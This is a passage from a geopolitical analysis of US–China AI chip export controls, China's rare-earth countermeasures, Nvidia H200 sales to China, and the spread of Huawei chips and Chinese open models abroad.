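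Brazil's place among the five is harder to explain. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports only that the commerce secretary found a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion in all of them. Brazil has plentiful renewable electricity and large deposits of rare earths, and TikTok has announced a big data centre there, so it has something both sides want. That makes it a better candidate for a Gulf-style bargain than Thailand, but none had followed by early December.

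### When the supplier can switch it off

The governments that had gone furthest in adopting American AI had another reason to feel exposed. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered a leading American AI company to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it turned the models off for everybody. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity* that businesses and government bodies in allied countries lost access without warning and had no claim under their contracts.

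Woodward and Rogoyski write about models rather than chips, and the difference affects bargaining power. A country can lose access overnight to a model that runs in an American company's data centre. Chips in Johor or Abu Dhabi keep working after a dispute, at least until they break or become obsolete, which gives the host country a few years to find another supplier or repair relations with Washington. This gives governments a good reason to want chips on their own soil, and it makes even 50,000 H100s worth more than their speed alone would suggest.

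They add that two countries hold about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run leading AI systems, and that most states cannot train such systems at the leaders' pace. They argue that smaller states can instead negotiate guarantees of access, pool their resources, and run open-weight models on hardware they control.

Countries between the blocs have the most room to bargain over AI models. They have in effect one supplier of chips but two of models, because anyone can download Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is only months behind the best closed models on public sale. If a government runs Kimi on Nvidia chips it has already bought, it is hard for Washington to cut it off quickly, and Beijing can't take back weights that Moonshot has published. When the chips wear out, the government will still need an American licence or a much better offer from Huawei to replace them.

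## Has China gained leverage over the countries that restrict it?

In November 2025 the United States suspended one of its export controls so that China would suspend a set of new controls on rare earths. A country under restrictions usually supplies other things, and if it supplies enough of them it can bargain. China has won most of its concessions through minerals. It has gained less from its market for AI chips, and its open models are used all over the world but don't yet give Beijing much leverage.

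### Gallium, germanium and rare earths

Gallium is used in radar, and germanium in infrared lenses. The rare earths are 17 metals, some of which are used in the strong, heat-resistant magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. China produces nearly all of the world's new gallium. It also refines more than 90% of the rare earths, according to Global Rift's newsletter article *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

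China restricts these materials alone, but it supplies so much of them that it hardly needs partners. If a country buys 90% of its supply from China, and other producers can replace only a tenth of what China withholds, a complete cutoff would leave the country 81% short, by the formula used earlier for lost trade.

Beijing began to require export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023, after Japan's controls on chipmaking equipment took effect and before the Dutch ones did. On 3 December 2024, the day after BIS announced its controls on high-bandwidth memory, China banned most sales to the United States of dual-use items related to gallium, germanium, antimony and very hard materials such as industrial diamonds (王, 2026, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*). Chinese officials would also check more strictly who was buying graphite and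 why.

American imports of antimony from Thailand and Mexico jumped in the few months after China banned exports of the metal to the United States. This suggests that Chinese antimony was still reaching the United States through other countries. Nvidia's chips were getting into China in a similar way.

China imposed its rare-earth controls, by contrast, in response to tariffs. In April 2025, two days after Trump announced new tariffs on most of the world, China began to require licences to export seven rare earths, including two that magnets need to withstand heat. *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that the disruption threatened factory production in the United States and Europe. Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week in May because it was short of magnets.

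China was retaliating against tariffs, but the settlement also covered chips. In July the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip in China again, three months after stopping the sales. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the government had put this "in the trade deal with the magnets". His statement is unusually direct evidence that the United States relaxed its chip controls in exchange for Chinese minerals.

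### The exchange of autumn 2025

The next confrontation began with BIS's affiliates rule, which extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least 50 percent owned by listed firms.

| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | BIS publishes the affiliates rule | – |
| 9 October 2025 | – | Announces controls on five more rare earths, battery materials, industrial diamonds and some foreign-made goods |
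| 10 October 2025 | Trump threatens an extra 100% tariff and controls on "critical software" | – |
| 30 October 2025 | Trump agrees a truce with Xi in South Korea | Xi agrees a truce with Trump |
| 10 November 2025 | Suspends the affiliates rule for a year and cuts a tariff from 20% to 10% | Suspends the October controls for a year, and the ban on gallium and germanium until 27 November 2026 |
| 9 November 2026 | Extends its suspension to 10 January 2027 | Extends its suspension of the October controls to 10 January 2027 |
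| 24 November 2026 | – | Extends its suspension of the gallium and germanium ban to 27 January 2027 |

The affiliates rule alarmed Beijing because it could have extended the restrictions to thousands of companies that BIS had never named. Ten days later, China responded with measures modelled on American law. A foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to export magnets and certain other goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. Beijing would also have extended its own blacklist to the majority-owned subsidiaries of listed firms. It planned to decide case by case whether anyone could use the materials to make advanced chips, which might have delayed production at TSMC in Taiwan. Chinese officials had probably prepared the measures months before, since ten days is very little time to draft them.

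On paper, Washington gave up more, because its rule was already in force and most of China's October controls were not. The pause described in AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) covers the October measures, but China still requires the licences it introduced in April for the original seven elements, according to Global Rift. China also still bans sales of dual-use goods to American military users, according to *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper. That ban may be easy to evade because it relies on telling military buyers from civilian ones. The United States gave up that approach for AI chips in 2022 because it didn't work.

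The value of the affiliates rule is harder to judge. In its Federal Register notice (2025), BIS estimated that suspending the rule for a year would save exporters only 245 licence applications. This surely understates the rule's importance, because many exporters would have dropped a doubtful customer without applying. The same notice set the rule to return automatically in November 2026. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (BIS, 2026) moved that date to 10 January 2027, when the rule will return unless BIS acts again.

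The United States kept the controls that mattered most to it, those on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. So the exchange shows that Washington needed rare earths more than it needed the affiliates rule, but not that China could use rare earths to end the chip controls.

China's advantage in such a dispute is that withholding magnets does visible harm sooner than withholding chips. A car factory without magnets stops within weeks, and voters notice, whereas a chip shortage delays an AI company's next model, with no clear date on which the harm occurred. A government that wants a quick settlement will therefore tend to concede more to the supplier of magnets, even if chips are worth more in the long run.

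American allies are exposed in the same way. Nexperia, a Dutch company that makes cheap, simple chips for cars, belongs to a Chinese firm on the Entity List, so the affiliates rule covered Nexperia. On the day BIS published the rule, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia's major decisions, citing poor governance. China responded by blocking exports from the company's plant in Dongguan, which packages most of its chips. Within weeks, European carmakers warned that production lines might stop. China eased the block after Trump and Xi met, and on 19 November the Dutch government suspended its order.

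A better test of whether China can prevent new American controls came in November 2026, when it failed to stop one. BIS announced its rule on rented computing power three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, when the truce had less than two months left. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, but a week later it extended the suspension of its ban on gallium and germanium exports.

Analysts disagree about what this restraint means. In China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says Beijing badly needs to stop the "spiral of additional export controls" and sees Trump as its best hope of doing so. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes analysts who think Xi is winning by dragging out the talks. In the same report,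 Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, says Beijing has learned to fulfil its promises "step by step" so that it always has something left to withhold. Rare-earth shipments are still far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025.

Both readings could be right, because Beijing may fear more chip controls and still be saving its strongest threat for a harsher measure than the November rule, such as the MATCH Act.

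China's threat to restrict rare-earth exports will weaken if China uses it too often. In 2010 China restricted rare-earth shipments to Japan during a territorial dispute. Japan then helped finance Lynas, an Australian producer, and over roughly a decade reduced China's share of its rare-earth imports from about 90% to about 60%. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy a stake in the American miner MP Materials and guaranteed it a minimum price. The Japanese case suggests that such efforts work, but so slowly that China will keep considerable leverage into the 2030s.

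### Do American chips keep China dependent?

Supporters of chip sales think the United States can have leverage of its own if China keeps buying. Most AI developers write their programs with CUDA, Nvidia's software, which runs only on Nvidia's chips. If Chinese engineers keep using it, switching to Huawei later will be harder. Nvidia also gets revenue that would otherwise help Huawei improve its products. Lutnick said in July 2025 that the aim was to sell China enough to get its developers "addicted to the American technology stack".

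Opponents of selling chips to China reply that its AI companies lack computing power more than anything else, so the sales give away the advantage that the controls were meant to protect. They also think that keeping Chinese developers reliant on American software matters little if Beijing is determined to end that reliance anyway.

A chip good enough to keep Chinese engineers using Nvidia is usually good enough to help them train better models. A government could try to allow only enough sales to keep them using Nvidia, but that assumes the Chinese government will cooperate.

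Beijing mostly hasn't.

| Period | American policy | Chinese policy | Nvidia's sales of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–April 2025 | H20 allowed until the April ban | No known limit | $4.6 billion of H20s |
| August–October 2025 | H20 allowed, with 15% of revenue for the US government | Officials discourage purchases | About $50 million of H20s |
| January–July 2026 | H200 allowed case by case, with a 25% tariff | Large imports not approved | Negligible |
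| August–October 2026 | H200 licences for at least ten Chinese companies | Limited import licences | $2.4 billion of H200-generation products |
| November 2026 | Licences still possible | Large imports still not approved | Nvidia stops shipping |

The April 2025 ban cost Nvidia $4.5 billion in unsold stock and commitments to suppliers. It also gave Chinese companies a good reason not to rely on the H20, since Washington had just shown that it could suddenly cut off the supply. When sales became legal again, China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about the chip's security and officials pressed companies to buy domestic chips. Lutnick had undermined the plan to make customers dependent by describing it on television, and Chinese officials reportedly found his remark about addiction insulting.

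The payments to the US government have also been small. Fifteen per cent of $50 million is $7.5 million, and the administration had still not published a rule for collecting it when Nvidia reported its results in late August 2025. For the H200, the administration used a tariff instead. *Trump Administration Takes Several Trade Actions Targeting Advanced AI Semiconductors* (2026), by the American law firm Pillsbury, describes the two narrow bands of chips it covers. One band, which includes the H200, covers chips with a total processing performance between 14,000 and 17,500 and memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes a second. The other includes AMD's MI325X. Chips for American data centres are exempt, so in practice the tariff falls on chips bound for China. A 25 per cent tariff on $2.4 billion of chips would raise $600 million, but the amount may be lower because, according to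 Pillsbury, importers can sometimes avoid duty on goods brought in only for testing.

Beijing was reluctant to accept Nvidia's H200 chip from the start. When BIS eased its policy in January, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, was already describing China as "rejecting" the chip (Roy 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). In July more Chinese buyers had American licences, but deliveries were still negligible (Li 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*).

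In August, ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 Nvidia H200 chips, the first sizeable deliveries, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). China had begun issuing its own import licences by then. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the United States was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but that Beijing required most of them to stay outside the mainland.

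Many H200s seem to have reached Hong Kong. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), another Reuters report, cites two people who said that about 600,000 were waiting there in early November. This number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, because at $30,000 each the chips would be worth $18 billion, more than seven times the sales Nvidia reported for the quarter. Nvidia may not yet have recorded most of them as sold, or the sources may have been wrong.

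Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200-generation chips to China. Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, gave no reason, and AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) leaves open whether the halt is permanent. Beijing's limits on imports are one likely cause. Pressure in Washington is another, because the halt came days after Jensen Huang's resignation and the new American rule. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes Nvidia's chairman, Harvey Jones, as saying only that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace".

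Supporters of sales are right that Chinese companies still want Nvidia's products. By the end of October, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, roughly three times the price a year earlier. Reuters also reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had placed orders worth over $35 billion for more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weak enough to comply with US rules. If Beijing lets those orders through, the cards will do more to keep Chinese engineers on Nvidia's software than the H200 has.

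Opponents are right about the computing power. If all 600,000 chips exist and Beijing lets them in, they will add about a third to the computing power inside China at the end of 2025. That is also close to the computing power of all the chips Huawei will make this year, if its 1.5 million chips are each half as fast as an H100. Even the small deliveries help, because a company with 10,000 H200s could repeat the main training of DeepSeek's V3 model in about 12 days.

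But both sides assumed that Chinese companies would decide how many chips to buy. Chinese officials reportedly told companies in July that they could have limited numbers of H200s for training models, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, and should run their models on Chinese chips where possible. This policy lets companies use American chips for training, where Huawei's chips are weakest, and keeps the rest of the market for Huawei. Beijing accepts some dependence on American chips, but much less than Lutnick had in mind.

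There is little sign so far that refusing chips gives China leverage over Washington. Nvidia has plenty of other customers, while Chinese companies had to pay triple for servers. An earlier attempt to use access to the Chinese market as leverage also failed. In May 2023 China barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying memory chips from the American company Micron, and five months later BIS tightened its controls. Refusing the H200 does protect China against a future ban, because Washington can't threaten to cut off chips that China never let in.

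### Chinese chips abroad

Huawei has done well at home. Eric Xu, one of its chairmen, said in September 2026 that its Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), though he conceded that good figures for Nvidia's share are hard to find. The claim is plausible, but it is weak evidence that Huawei's chips are competitive, because neither Washington nor Beijing freely allows Nvidia's best products into China.

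Huawei has attracted attention abroad but few known orders for its AI chips. Patrick (2026) reported in *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* that in June 2026 the company was still only considering whether to offer Ascend chips in the region. Huawei is also bidding for a government data centre in Egypt, and Сизов (2026) says in *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США* that the Trump administration was preparing a rival offer there.

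Malaysia is the most important case. In September its government was seriously considering Huawei's 910C chips for a national AI project worth 2 billion ringgit ($494 million), more than a year after it had disowned a smaller plan, but it had not announced a supplier. Choosing Huawei would make it the first foreign government known to pick Chinese AI chips over American ones, according to Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project*. Malaysia now also has to consider American licences for all its other data centres.

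Even if Huawei won in Malaysia, the sale would be small. If half the budget went to chips at $25,000 each, Huawei would supply about 10,000 of them, less than 1% of its expected output for the year. It can therefore fill a few such contracts for prestige even while customers at home are short of chips, but supplying a region the size of South-East Asia would be much harder.

The American rules both help and hinder Huawei abroad, as they do at home. Treating countries such as Malaysia as suspects gives their governments a reason to consider Huawei's chips, but the limits on chipmaking machines and memory leave Huawei with few to sell. So far the shortage has had the larger effect. That could change if Huawei's production rises. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that the company's next chip, the Ascend 960, is due on sale in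 2027.

### Chinese models abroad

China's AI models have spread much further than its chips because models can be copied without a factory. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, found that Chinese models received about 17% of downloads there in the year to August 2025, and American models just under 16%. OpenRouter, a service that routes users' requests to models from many companies, found that Chinese open models handled about 13% of its traffic over a similar period, up from about 1% in late 2024. These figures are old for this field, and they come from sites that attract developers who like to experiment. A download also doesn't prove that anyone used the model. Still, both sources point to rapid growth from a very small share.

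*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* finds that American and Chinese scientists use Chinese open models in their papers at broadly similar rates, and that researchers at American companies use them too. But American patents almost never mention Qwen or DeepSeek, although they often mention ChatGPT and Llama. The study suggests that lawyers and cautious customers discourage companies from disclosing that they use Chinese models. Publication delays could also explain part of the gap, since patent applications usually become public 18 months after filing and DeepSeek was not famous until January 2025.

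The Chinese government was already promoting open innovation in 2015, so the controls can't have started China's interest in open software, but they may well have strengthened it. A company with too few chips can't run its model for millions of foreign customers, but if it publishes the weights, customers can run the model on their own chips. Publishing is also a cheap way for a little-known company to find users, so some Chinese firms would have done it without the controls. Alibaba released more than 100 open models from one family in 2024, although it was not the company with the fewest chips.

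The phone industry has a clearer precedent. After American restrictions cut Huawei off from parts of Google's Android system, the company developed its own open operating system, and other Chinese companies began to build on that system. The study treats the rise of open AI models as a similar response, but its evidence is that the rise coincided with the restrictions, which is weaker than the evidence for Huawei.

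The shortage of chips also limits what China gains from these users. Someone in Brazil who runs Kimi on rented Nvidia chips may pay Moonshot nothing, while Nvidia and the data centre both get paid. The US government can also still try to limit that person's computing power by restricting access to the chips.

Open models also don't give Beijing much to withhold. It could tell Chinese companies to stop publishing new ones, but a government that had built its services on Qwen could keep using the version it had. It would fall behind only gradually, with time to move to another model. That is a much weaker threat than stopping a shipment of magnets. Open models do give China influence in other ways, since engineers get used to Chinese tools and Chinese companies learn from what foreigners build with them. The Trump administration evidently takes this influence seriously, because in November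 it was considering whether to require American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models.
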